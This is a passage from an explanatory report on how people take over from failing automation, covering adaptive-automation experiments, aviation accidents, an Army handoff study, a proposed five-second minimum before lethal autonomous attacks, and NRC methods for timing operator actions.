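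In a 2013 experiment with a simulated robot arm, Li and colleagues let both the person and the software change the automation, and the person could override the software. Participants preferred this arrangement, and they generally performed better and had a lower workload than with fixed automation or when only the person or only the software could make changes. When asked about the two kinds of change separately, they preferred their own commands because the software's changes, which were based on performance, sometimes confused them.

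Only one of the studies directly tested whether changing the level of automation helps people notice when it fails. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engines. After taking over the monitoring for a period, people were about 66% better at noticing when the software failed. But the software handed over the task on a schedule, not in response to workload, so the benefit may have come simply from doing the job by hand. A plant could arrange that without sensors to measure workload. NuScale planned to have its operators occasionally do some normally automated tasks by hand.

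Most participants in these studies were students using simplified simulations. O'Hara and Higgins therefore treated the results as a guide for developing adaptive systems and called for tests with professionals in realistic settings.

### When a change comes as a surprise

When a system changes its own level of automation, the operator doesn't have to request the change, but may be interrupted or confused by it. Di Nocera and colleagues demonstrated this in 2007 with a version of Tetris that sometimes showed players where a falling block would land. Both gaining and losing this help disrupted the players' concentration. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found in 2011 that switching levels of automation harmed performance when people were already busy. Adaptive systems are most likely to step in at those times.

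The operator may also miss a change or misunderstand it. Silva and Hansman described this problem in 2015 for the computers that manage an airliner's flight. A more prominent display can help when the computer changes mode and the pilot does not notice, but a routine check of the current mode may be more useful when the pilot expects a change that never happens.

O'Hara and Higgins give the example of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco in 2013, killing three people. The pilots believed the automatic throttle was controlling their speed, but it was in a mode that did not do so. They did not know they needed to take over, and by the time they realized it, the aircraft was too slow to climb away.

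Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board, was a clearer case of a forced change of control. Its airspeed sensors failed over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude in turbulence. The pilot at the controls made excessive inputs, including a sharp pull upwards. French investigators concluded that the crew probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings.

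Nuclear designers have been cautious about letting software make this decision. O'Hara and Higgins describe the industry's adaptive systems as operator commanded, but General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor is a partial exception. Its operators choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic control of normal operations, but the automation reverts to manual by itself after an emergency shutdown or a turbine trip. The operators must therefore take over just as their workload rises. The danger is limited because the automation does not control the plant's safety equipment.

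### The Army's test of voluntary and forced handoffs

In 2025, the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether pilots do better if they decide when control changes hands. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The Army funded the work as laboratory research and has not fielded the system.

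The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They had to put out warning lights within five seconds, retune a radio when they heard their call sign, keep a drifting circle on a target and hold two fuel tanks near a set level. Software could take over any of these tasks, but it performed only about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

The software did not measure the aviators' state. It used a model that assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of tasks and could predict workload five seconds ahead. This let the researchers study changes of control, or handoffs, without first having to solve the problem of measuring workload. They varied two things:

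- **Handoff.** In a voluntary handoff, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the software or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In a forced handoff, the software moved the task itself and the aviator could not reverse the change.
- **Display.** The explanatory display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change. The plain display had only the switches.

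Each participant worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations. The researchers froze the screen at intervals to test situation awareness, and measured workload and trust in the automation. They reported effect sizes as η², which here is the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for after removing consistent differences between people.

| Factor | Workload | Situation awareness | Trust |
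|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or forced handoff | .07 (not significant) | .58 | .34 |
| Explanatory or plain display | .35 | .29 | .11 (not significant) |

The effect sizes do not show which condition was better or by how much. The averages below, calculated from the published results, show this for four of the six individual measures on which voluntary and forced handoffs differed significantly. The other two measures describe how the aviators' gaze moved around the screen.

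| Measure | Voluntary | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what was happening (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Knowing the current readings (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Radio task (score out of 100) | 69 | 44 |
| Time spent looking at the fuel task while the software ran it | 13% | 26% |

Part of the gain in understanding may come from how the researchers tested it. In one question, they asked which tasks had been automatic in the previous round, and aviators who had worked the switches themselves would find this easier to remember. But knowing who controls what is useful in itself, as the Asiana crash shows.

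The aviators also did much better on the radio task with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because a forced change could come in the middle of a message. However, they knew less about the current readings, possibly because considering each suggestion distracted them from the tasks. Vogl and colleagues recommend always preferring voluntary handoffs to support awareness, but they don't weigh the poorer knowledge of current readings.

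The evidence on trust is weaker. The aviators' answers to the trust questionnaire hardly differed between voluntary and forced handoffs. The only individual measure that differed significantly was how long they looked at the fuel task while the software ran it. Vogl and colleagues interpreted less looking as more trust. But with forced handoffs, the task could return to the aviators at any moment, so watching it was a sensible way to prepare. The software also made mistakes, so less watching was not necessarily better.

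Voluntary handoffs may also weaken the system's control over workload. The workload predicted by the model varied little between aviators when handoffs were forced (standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6 on the two displays), but much more when they were voluntary (more than 8 on both). Some aviators probably ignored or missed many of the suggestions, which left them with much more work than others.

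### Did the explanatory display raise workload?

Vogl and colleagues predicted that explaining the automation would reduce workload. They concluded that it increased it, but their averages do not support this. They recommended plain displays by default in demanding flight, with explanations available on request or during training.

| Measure | Explanatory display | Plain display |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at multitasking | 0.80 | 0.63 |
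| Warning-light task (score out of 100) | 67 | 65 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100, not significant) | 61 | 61 |
| Understanding what was happening (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Predicting what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The displays differed significantly on only two workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and both were better with the explanatory display. The aviators rated their own workload almost the same across displays. Before the analysis, the researchers reversed the performance scores so that a higher number meant more workload. They may later have read the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment does not show that the explanatory display increased workload.

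The results for awareness have a similar problem. On average, aviators understood the situation better with the plain display, but they predicted what would happen next more than twice as well with the explanatory display. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the plain display helped with both. A designer might reasonably choose either display, depending on whether understanding or prediction matters more for the task.

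An extra panel can still distract a busy pilot, and its usefulness probably depends on what it explains. The Army's panel explained why the software proposed moving a task, but not where the software was likely to make mistakes. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a 2025 study whose title reports that explaining an AI system's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task. Such an explanation might have helped the Patriot crews, who did not know when to doubt their software.

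### When there is no time to ask

The case for voluntary handoffs is strongest for comprehension, but the experiment does not establish that they make takeovers safer. The sample was small, and the aviators performed a desktop task with nothing at stake. The software never failed outright, so nobody had to take over from it without warning. Vogl and colleagues do not report takeover times, although the simulation logged each handoff. They also did not test a forced handoff with a countdown or a way to reverse it, so it is unclear whether the aviators benefited from giving consent or from knowing that a change was coming.

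Requiring an operator's consent before a handover lets the operator prepare to take control. Suppose the operator needs four seconds to understand a task. If the machine can keep running the task for ten seconds, the operator can study it first and then accept it. If the machine can run it for only two seconds, the operator has to take control before understanding the task, and asking for consent would only waste time.

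Asking for consent before a machine takes over a person's work only works if the person can answer. A pilot who has fainted cannot, and a badly overloaded one may not notice the question. Vogl and colleagues accept forced takeovers in emergencies, provided the system gives the pilot a clear justification and a quick way to regain control.

In a 2014 driving experiment, Itoh and Inagaki compared three ways for a car to prevent a dangerous lane change. It could sound an alert, stiffen the steering wheel or take over the steering. Taking over prevented collisions most effectively, but drivers liked it least. Inagaki and Sheridan had suggested in 2012 that people accept a machine doing something they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Fighter pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS fits this pattern.

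A system can also request approval and act if nobody responds. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, the software fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Treating silence as consent may be reasonable for a task the machine can do safely. It is much riskier when the machine is handing a task back, because an operator who does not respond may not be ready to take it.

### Combining human and machine judgement

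The Army Research Laboratory has proposed a different approach, in which control does not have to pass entirely between person and machine. Its Privileged Sensing Framework combines input from both and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable at that moment. The laboratory's announcement, published in R&D World as *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2017), describes the person as "a special class of sensor" rather than the final authority. The Office of the Secretary of Defense began funding the research in 2013.

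An example shows how such weighting could work, although the framework may use a different formula. A person and a machine each classify a radar track that is equally likely to be an aircraft or a missile. The machine is right 80% of the time. The person is right 90% of the time when alert but only 60% when tired. The person classifies the track as an aircraft, and the machine classifies it as a missile.

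| Person's condition | Odds of aircraft to missile | Chance it is an aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | (0.9 × 0.2) to (0.1 × 0.8) | 69% |
| Tired | (0.6 × 0.2) to (0.4 × 0.8) | 27% |

The system would therefore accept an alert person's decision but override a tired person's. The figures are invented. The calculation assumes that the person and the machine make mistakes independently. That assumption would have been false for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because their identification check repeated evidence the software had already used. Counting both would have made the system overestimate the probability that the Tornado was a missile.

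The system also needs a good estimate of the person's reliability, which is as hard to estimate as workload. *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (2023) offers one method. A person watching a moving target draws a rough outline around its position, and the software combines the drawing with sensor data while updating its estimate of the person's reliability. The method worked in simulations, but the task was much simpler than running a reactor or deciding whether to fire.

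The Army laboratory reported that its framework significantly improved joint performance in simulations, but the announcement gives no figures. It is also unclear about who would be in charge. According to the announcement, the framework preserves the human as a "central authority", but the human would not be the "absolute command arbiter". A designer would have to settle who has the final say before using the framework for a decision that could kill someone.

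Combining inputs works better for estimates than for actions. If a person and a machine give different estimates of the distance to an obstacle, the system can use a weighted average. But if the person steers left around the obstacle and the machine steers right, an average could send the vehicle straight into it. The system has to follow one or the other, so the designer still has to decide which one takes control.

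## The proposed five-second minimum before a lethal engagement

US policy on autonomous weapons sets no minimum time for a person to consider a machine's decision to kill. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to require a minimum time budget of five seconds. ARI took the number partly from research on drivers, so the proposal depends on whether a time measured in driving holds for the very different task of considering a decision to kill.

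### What the policy requires now

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. Its definitions, as quoted by ARI, class a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and as semi-autonomous if a person selects the targets. The directive allows both kinds, provided that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify what levels are appropriate. ARI argues that an operator who merely glances at a recommendation could satisfy this requirement.

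ARI adopts its terms from Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for that person's approval. A weapon with a human on the loop acts without waiting, but a person supervises it and can intervene. When the human is out of the loop, they cannot observe and correct the weapon in time. Takeover time therefore affects the classification, because a supervised weapon that acts faster than its supervisor can intervene is fully autonomous in practice.

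The 2023 directive was still in force in June 2026. That month, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a Bloomberg report. The memorandum was probably the order that Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

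The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 had already called for adoption at "wartime speed". ARI sees this as a judgment that delay is worse than leaving questions about safety and oversight unresolved. The strategy did not replace the directive, but it gave programme managers a reason to interpret the word "appropriate" broadly.

### What ARI wants Congress to do

The proposal would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack and the attack itself. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be told, as with covert action.

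By default, the rule would cover attacks on people and on "platforms" such as ships, aircraft and vehicles. Time-critical defences would be exempt. A shorter ARI article, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, gives as examples systems that protect a vehicle from an incoming rocket within milliseconds and guns that shoot down mortar shells.

ARI also wants developers to show, before they win a contract, that an AI system is reliable and that people can understand and oversee it. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

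The proposal does not specify what happens when the five seconds end. ARI writes that the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the default, which implies that a person must approve each attack. But a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless somebody objects is still autonomous under the directive, because no person has selected the target. If Congress wants human approval, the law has to require it as well as a delay.

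In ARI's version, the five seconds start when the machine makes a recommendation, whether or not the operator is looking at the screen. If four recommendations arrive together, an operator who divides the time equally has 1.25 seconds for each. Congress could prevent this by forbidding the five-second periods to overlap, but the last of the four attacks would then have to wait 20 seconds.

### Where three and seven seconds come from

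ARI derives the five-second minimum from three other numbers. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and that their comprehension improves until about seven seconds. The third number, ten seconds, comes from a different source.

For the first two, ARI cites an experiment reported in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). The researchers showed 34 people at an engineering university 24 animated clips each of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, the viewers placed the cars on a plan of the road from memory and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or the same speed, with no time limit.

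People who had watched for 3 seconds put the cars in the right lanes about as well as people who had watched for longer. Counts of the cars improved little after about 7 seconds, and estimates of the cars' positions improved little after about 12. Judgments of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

The table shows how much people improved as the clips became longer. Each figure is the average improvement divided by its standard deviation across people. A figure of 0.5 is a moderate gain, and a negative figure means people did slightly worse.

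| What people reproduced | 1 to 3 s | 3 to 7 s | 7 to 12 s | 12 to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Positions of cars | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Relative speeds | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Overall layout | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Only the last row fits ARI's account, with a clear gain between 3 and 7 seconds and little afterwards. In the other three rows, people gained more than twice as much between 7 and 12 seconds as between 3 and 7. These gains are a poor basis for an exact threshold because clips of different lengths also showed different traffic, and some scenes were harder than others.

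Lu and colleagues did not test five seconds. They also did not test anything between one and three seconds, so their results cannot show that awareness begins at three. ARI may have taken the three-second figure from a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. The minimum was three seconds, but people generally took 12 to feel that they had seen enough.

The seven-second figure has more support. In a later paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter summarised earlier research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. This is an argument for a minimum of seven seconds rather than five.

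Lu, Coster and de Winter concluded that no single warning time suits every situation, because the time people need depends so much on the traffic. They also thought their results might underestimate the time real drivers need. Their viewers were young, had no other task to distract them and knew they would have to reproduce the scene.

### The ten-second figure

ARI uses ten seconds in two opposite ways. In the policy paper, it cites the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that a ten-second engagement is too short for the operator to override the machine, although the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. In the article, it cites research on how soldiers tell friends from enemies as evidence that waiting longer than ten seconds has real disadvantages.

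Bryant and Smith, of Canada's defence research agency, reported that research in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). In their first experiment, 24 people played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a modified computer game. Figures came into view one at a time, and the players had to shoot enemies and spare friends, whom they could tell apart by uniform, weapon and posture. Players shot fewer friends when they had either a device on the rifle that lit up blue when they checked a friendly soldier or a hand-held map showing the positions of friendly soldiers.

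In the second experiment, another 24 people used the map, but in two of the four rounds it showed where the friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. Players shot far more friendly soldiers in those rounds, and a warning about the lag did not help. They hit over 90% of the enemies in every round, so the old information mainly made them too ready to fire. They may have assumed that a figure with no blue dot beside it was an enemy.

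The ten seconds were therefore the age of the information on the map. Players could fire without waiting and had no time limit for deciding. Bryant and Smith called the choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and did not test any other lag. They also did not analyse response times, because they could not tell when a player had first noticed a figure. *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking* (Bryant, 2012), a follow-up that added civilians to the scene, again described the problem as a "lag in data updating". Neither study supports a ten-second limit on decision time, in either of ARI's senses.

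The experiments suggest that a law imposing a delay should also require the display to keep updating. If the software freezes the picture when it recommends an attack, the operator's information will be five seconds old when the delay ends, and a friendly soldier may have walked into the target area. Updating matters most when the delay gives the software time to correct itself, as it probably would have done with the Tornado.

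### From watching a road to judging a target

Even a reliable threshold for drivers might not apply to weapons. Participants in the motorway experiment had to remember where the cars were, but not work out which ones mattered. Lu and colleagues accept that they mainly measured perception, the first stage of situation awareness, whereas ARI writes of gains in comprehension. Participants also did not have to decide or do anything during the clip, while an operator would have to perceive, understand, decide and act within the five seconds.

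Extra time usually helps a driver, who sees more of what matters by watching the road for longer, but an operator may learn nothing by looking at a target symbol for longer, because the evidence against it is elsewhere. ARI illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with an imagined naval officer whose software classifies an approaching boat as hostile with 94% confidence. To challenge that classification, she would have to find out whether the radio signals it detected came from that boat, and whether the software's training data included boats of that type seen from that angle. She could not do either in five seconds, and perhaps not in a minute.

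Some differences favour the weapons operator over the driver. One target may be easier to judge than six moving cars, and a trained crew should recognise familiar patterns faster than a student does. Refusing an attack can take a single button press, while a driver has to steer and brake. Five seconds might be plenty for an operator to notice that the target is an ambulance, but the driving experiments cannot show which military decisions are this easy.

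People also differ in how long they need to take over. If weapons operators vary as widely as drivers do, a single minimum that is long enough for the typical operator would still be too short for some.

### The case for a minimum

A minimum can be useful even if nobody knows whether the ideal is five seconds or seven. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took an average of half a second to look up from what they were doing and 1.5 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. In another, few drivers given two seconds' warning of a hazard got past it safely, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better. A weapon that gives its supervisor one second to intervene is not really supervised, and Congress could rule out such weapons with either minimum.

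ARI's argument is strongest where it calls time a "necessary but insufficient condition" for human control. ARI also wants better training, displays that explain why the machine recommends an attack, and commanders who expect operators to question it. None of these helps an operator who has no time to use them. ARI also cites research by Mary Cummings, who found that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

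A fixed time is easier to enforce than the directive's wording because an inspector can confirm from a computer log that five seconds passed, but not that the operator's judgment was "appropriate". Commanders would have to justify removing people from these decisions, and Congress would learn from the waivers how often they do so.

Congress could treat five seconds as a provisional figure, like the nuclear industry's ten-minute rule, and pay for experiments on weapons crews. Researchers could give crews both right and wrong recommendations, vary the time available, and count the wrong attacks the crews stopped and the right ones that came too late. ARI says its number is "not arbitrary", which makes it harder to defend the figure as provisional.

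### The case against it

The rule could make human control look better than it is. After a mistaken attack, the military could cite the five seconds as proof that a person had been in control, even if the operator had learned nothing useful in that time. The operator might also take the blame, as the tactical director did after the loss of the F/A-18. ARI would address this by combining the delay with training and with tests before purchase, but Congress might pass only the delay, which is simpler and cheaper. Designers under pressure to make weapons faster might also treat the minimum as a target, although ARI stresses that commanders could require longer.

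The second objection is that a five-second wait would make some attacks come too late. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 250 metres in that time, and an aircraft at 250 metres a second covers 1.25 kilometres. A convoy under attack may not have that much distance. ARI concedes that the rule would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed. It replies that US forces already work with delays in their data, and that even fast systems such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis leave their supervisors a few seconds. But it puts those periods in the "low single-digit seconds", so the rule would lengthen some of them unless the systems were exempt.

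The exemption is meant for weapons that stop incoming munitions, but software often determines whether an object is a munition. Patriot's software reported an incoming missile before both of the 2003 shootdowns, so both engagements would probably have been exempt, although ARI uses them as evidence for the rule. Even without an exemption, the rule would not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado any more time.

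Congress could instead exempt only weapons that cannot hit anything except a projectile at close range. This would keep the exemption for vehicle protection systems and remove it from Patriot, which can shoot down aircraft. But Patriot crews would then lose five seconds against real ballistic missiles.

A five-second window is useless when a weapon has lost contact with its operator, because nobody can receive the recommendation. Yet ARI calls jammed communications the strongest military argument for autonomy. A weapon without contact would have to hold its fire or rely on a waiver that a commander had granted before launch, giving up human review of targets that nobody had yet seen. For these weapons, the conditions for granting a waiver would matter much more than the number of seconds.

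### The response from specialists, Congress and the Pentagon

A month before ARI's paper, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the main professional body for human factors research, proposed a broader restriction. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), it urged Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, power systems and other critical uses unless the AI has safeguards and has passed careful tests. The society published the statement during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use, and took Anthropic's side.

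HFES wanted operators to be able to see what the AI is doing, what it will do next and how well it can handle the current situation. It also wanted developers to test whether people can detect the AI's errors and respond to them. It did not propose a minimum time. Testing each system fits the evidence better than setting a single number, because the tests would show how long operators need with that system. But testing would be slower and harder to enforce, and HFES did not say how well operators would have to perform for a system to pass.

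A group of senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 11 March about civilian casualties in the Iran war. It is unclear whether any member of Congress has since put the five-second rule into a bill, which would also have to define the weapons it covers. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

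The Pentagon has meanwhile been preparing for more autonomy. In April it approved a new version of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report, quotes a chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

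A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This statement is consistent with the doctrine, which describes the future, but harder to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official meant only newer kinds of AI.

In October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). ARI had urged Congress to act before this kind of expansion, because rules about human control are harder to impose once the military has bought the weapons and built its plans around them.

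## Turning measured times into handover requirements

The time people need to take over depends on the system, so a designer can set a requirement for each handover by comparing the time available with the time operators take, instead of using a single legal minimum such as ARI's five seconds. The NRC developed a method for doing this for fires in nuclear plants. Its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) gives the agency's reviewers criteria for judging whether workers can act in time.

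In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of both the main safety equipment and its backups. The NRC then required plants to protect duplicate systems from a single fire, for example with a barrier that could withstand a three-hour fire. In the early 1990s, a common barrier material called Thermo-Lag turned out not to last as long as it should. Instead of replacing it, some plants relied on workers to operate valves and switches by hand during a fire.

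The NRC had not approved this, and in 2002 it told the industry that the practice broke the rules. It began writing a rule to allow manual actions that met certain criteria. It later abandoned the rule but kept using the criteria to review exemption requests. The 98-page *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions* is one plant's evaluation of its actions against those criteria.

The NRC distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. If a crew finishes in time in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably in varying conditions. Adapted to automated systems in general, the method has five steps:

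1. Identify the failure and what the operator would have to do about it.
2. Find the time available before action comes too late.
3. Measure the time required, using people like those who will do the job.
4. Add a margin for whatever the test left out.
5. If the time required plus the margin exceeds the time available, make the work quicker, slow the system down or automate the action.

The time required is longer than takeover time because it runs until the operator has completed the action, while takeover time ends at the first control input.

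### Finding the failure and the time available

Automation can fail in ways that are less obvious than a fire. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for finding such failures early in a design. The analyst draws the person and the machine as two loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks how the machine's output could go wrong, for example by being inaccurate or by changing sharply after a tiny change in the input. The analyst then traces the causes and effects of each failure through the diagram.

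Their example is a hypothetical AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The example draws on a real incident in 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. The AI could fail by making a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller might then start to ignore the AI, or follow its recommendations without understanding the reasons for them.

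If the cause is unusual traffic data, the AI could warn the controller that it is near the limits of its design. If small changes in the data keep reshuffling the order, the designer could make the AI wait for a larger change before revising the order. The method produces a list of failures but no times, and Larwood and colleagues suggest adding questions about timing later.

The NRC expects analysts to calculate the time available by assuming that the equipment fails at the worst plausible moment, which is not always the earliest. Losing the water supply to a reactor's steam generators is generally worse early on, when the core produces more heat. But a diesel generator that loses its cooling water while running under load might fail within three minutes. If it were idle, operators could keep it switched off until the water returned.

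### Measuring the time people need

The NRC expects each plant to time a full demonstration, from the first sign of fire until the workers have checked that their action worked. The plant picks an established crew at random and uses the smallest number of staff it would have on duty. Tools stay in their usual places, and workers start from where they would normally be. If a valve's handwheel tends to stick, nobody may loosen it before the test. Workers who would need breathing equipment in a real fire should wear it, and the plant should generally not count on an action if smoke could seriously affect visibility.

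One successful crew shows that an action is feasible, but not how much crews vary. For a handover with little time to spare, the designer needs to test many operators. A random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody from the slowest 5%. The designer would need to test 59 operators to be 95% sure of including at least one. Repeating the test with the same few people is a poor substitute because they get faster with practice. The designer should count anyone who never notices the failure as too late.

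The test should also cover conditions in which the automation performs badly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls for ways to test people and AI together at and beyond the AI's limits, and finds little guidance on how to do so. Older decision software gave consistent results, but a system that has learned from examples may fail on data only slightly different from them, and its operator may then have to do work that nobody planned for.

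Laboratory tests can miss such conditions. The report describes an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. A test can also go out of date when the world changes and no longer matches the AI's training data. The National Academies found that the Defense Department had no system for periodically checking its AI for this problem. A designer should therefore repeat the takeover tests when the software or its surroundings change, because operators may face failures that did not occur in the original tests.

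### How much margin to add

Workers in a real fire might meet a locked door, a faulty radio or water on the floor. In 2004, the NRC asked a panel of experts how much time to add for such delays and for differences between people. (It had considered using the data behind ANSI/ANS-58.8, but found them too broad.)

In one of the panel's scenarios, two workers protected a cooling system by disconnecting power and closing a valve. The scenario assumed that a demonstration had taken 24 minutes. The six experts estimated that the same work could take 28, 30, 33, 34, 35 or 46 minutes in a real fire. In a harder version, where the fire had already closed three valves, the assumed demonstration time was 32 minutes and the experts' estimates ranged from 43 to 60 minutes.

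The panel recommended that the time available be at least twice the demonstrated time, partly to let workers correct their own mistakes. The NRC included the panel's reasoning as an illustration and does not require a factor of two.

The factor is based on judgment because the panel had no suitable measurements and its scenarios were imaginary. Whether it is large enough also depends on which crew gives the demonstration. Suppose response times are log-normal and 95% of crews finish within twice the median time. Doubling the median crew's time would cover 95% of crews, but a randomly chosen crew may be unusually fast. The chance that another random crew takes more than twice as long as the first is about 12%.

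The spread may also be wider than that. In Oak Ridge's boiling-water study, the 95th percentile was more than twice the typical time for each of the ten events. But those were mostly quick first actions. A fire response has many steps, so a slow step may be offset by a quick one, and the total time probably varies less in proportion.

### A handover that passes at the median and fails at the 95th percentile

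In this hypothetical example, software controls a plant's cooling and fails with a valve nearly closed. The alarm sounds one minute after the failure, and if nobody intervenes, the plant is damaged at 13 minutes. Once the valve is open, the cooling needs two minutes to take effect. The operator therefore has ten minutes from the alarm to find the fault and open the valve by hand.

The designer tests a large group of trained operators without telling them when the failure will come. Their median time is 5 minutes and the 95th percentile is 12 minutes. The handover passes at the median, even if the designer doubles it as a margin, but fails at the 95th percentile. If the times are log-normal, about one operator in ten would be too late.

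The designer also adds 25% to the 95th percentile for conditions the test left out, such as a second alarm. This margin can be smaller than the NRC panel's because the percentile already covers differences between operators. The table compares the original design with two changes to it.

| Design | Time available | Median | 95th percentile | With 25% margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 min | 5 min | 12 min | 15 min | Fails |
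| Display shows which valve has failed | 10 min | 3 min | 7.2 min | 9 min | Passes |
| Plant runs at lower power | 16 min | 5 min | 12 min | 15 min | Passes |

The designer could also make the valve open automatically, as long as the mechanism does not depend on the failed software. Any of these changes would meet the requirement, but the designer would have to test the new display with operators before relying on the shorter times.

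Even the 95th percentile may be too lenient. If 20 plants each had one such failure a year and the time available equaled the 95th percentile takeover time, an operator at one of them would be late about once a year. A designer should choose a higher percentile when the harm is severe or the failure is common, although measuring it requires testing many more operators.

### When the margin is missing

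The NRC suggests shortening a manual response by storing tools where workers will need them, finding a better route or dividing the work among more people. A plant can also recalculate the time available if the original estimate was deliberately pessimistic. Recalculation does not make the plant safer, so the plant needs good evidence that the first estimate was too low. If there is still too little time, the plant has to rely on other protection, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

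In an automated system, the operator may lose most of the time working out what has happened. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, offer advice on making this easier. They wrote the guide for Mitre, with a co-author from the Air Force Research Laboratory, because developers seldom used the existing research when designing working systems. Four of its ten themes bear directly on handovers:

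- **Observability.** The operator can see what the automation is doing and what information it is using.
- **Predictability.** The operator can see what the automation will do next and where the present trend leads.
- **Directing attention.** The automation points out important changes and obstacles as they arise.
- **Directability.** The operator can stop the automation, change its course or take manual control.

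Idaho's participants might have benefited from a display that showed where a tank's level was heading. To turn the themes into requirements for a particular system, McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five experienced people in each role. The interviewer asks about difficult cases and how people notice that something is wrong. Their answers can reveal what a display needs to show, but the designer still has to time people using it.

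DARPA took up a related problem in its Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility (EDGE) programme. In DARPA's *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners* (2021), the programme's manager, Bart Russell, says that the easiest way to reduce an operator's workload is to show the operator less, but that an operator who sees less may not know how to respond when the automation fails. EDGE aimed to help operators understand how a system works, how close it is to its limits and what is happening around it, so that they could adapt to situations nobody had planned for.

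DARPA planned three kinds of design tool under EDGE: models of how much awareness a task demands, methods for building interfaces faster, and a test rig for trying out interfaces early. The models would be especially useful for handovers if they could predict how long an operator needs to understand a failure, but DARPA did not promise this in its announcement, and it is unclear what EDGE delivered.

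Designers can also gain time through graceful degradation, in which a failing system loses performance gradually or falls back to a simpler mode. Mitre's guide recommends making sure the operator knows when performance has degraded, because the operator cannot use the extra time if the system hides the early stages of a failure. A fallback mode can also depend on someone being present. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a self-driving car that responds to a fault by pulling over and waiting for instructions. This may work with a passenger inside, but if the owner starts using the car for unaccompanied deliveries, it may stop without anyone noticing.

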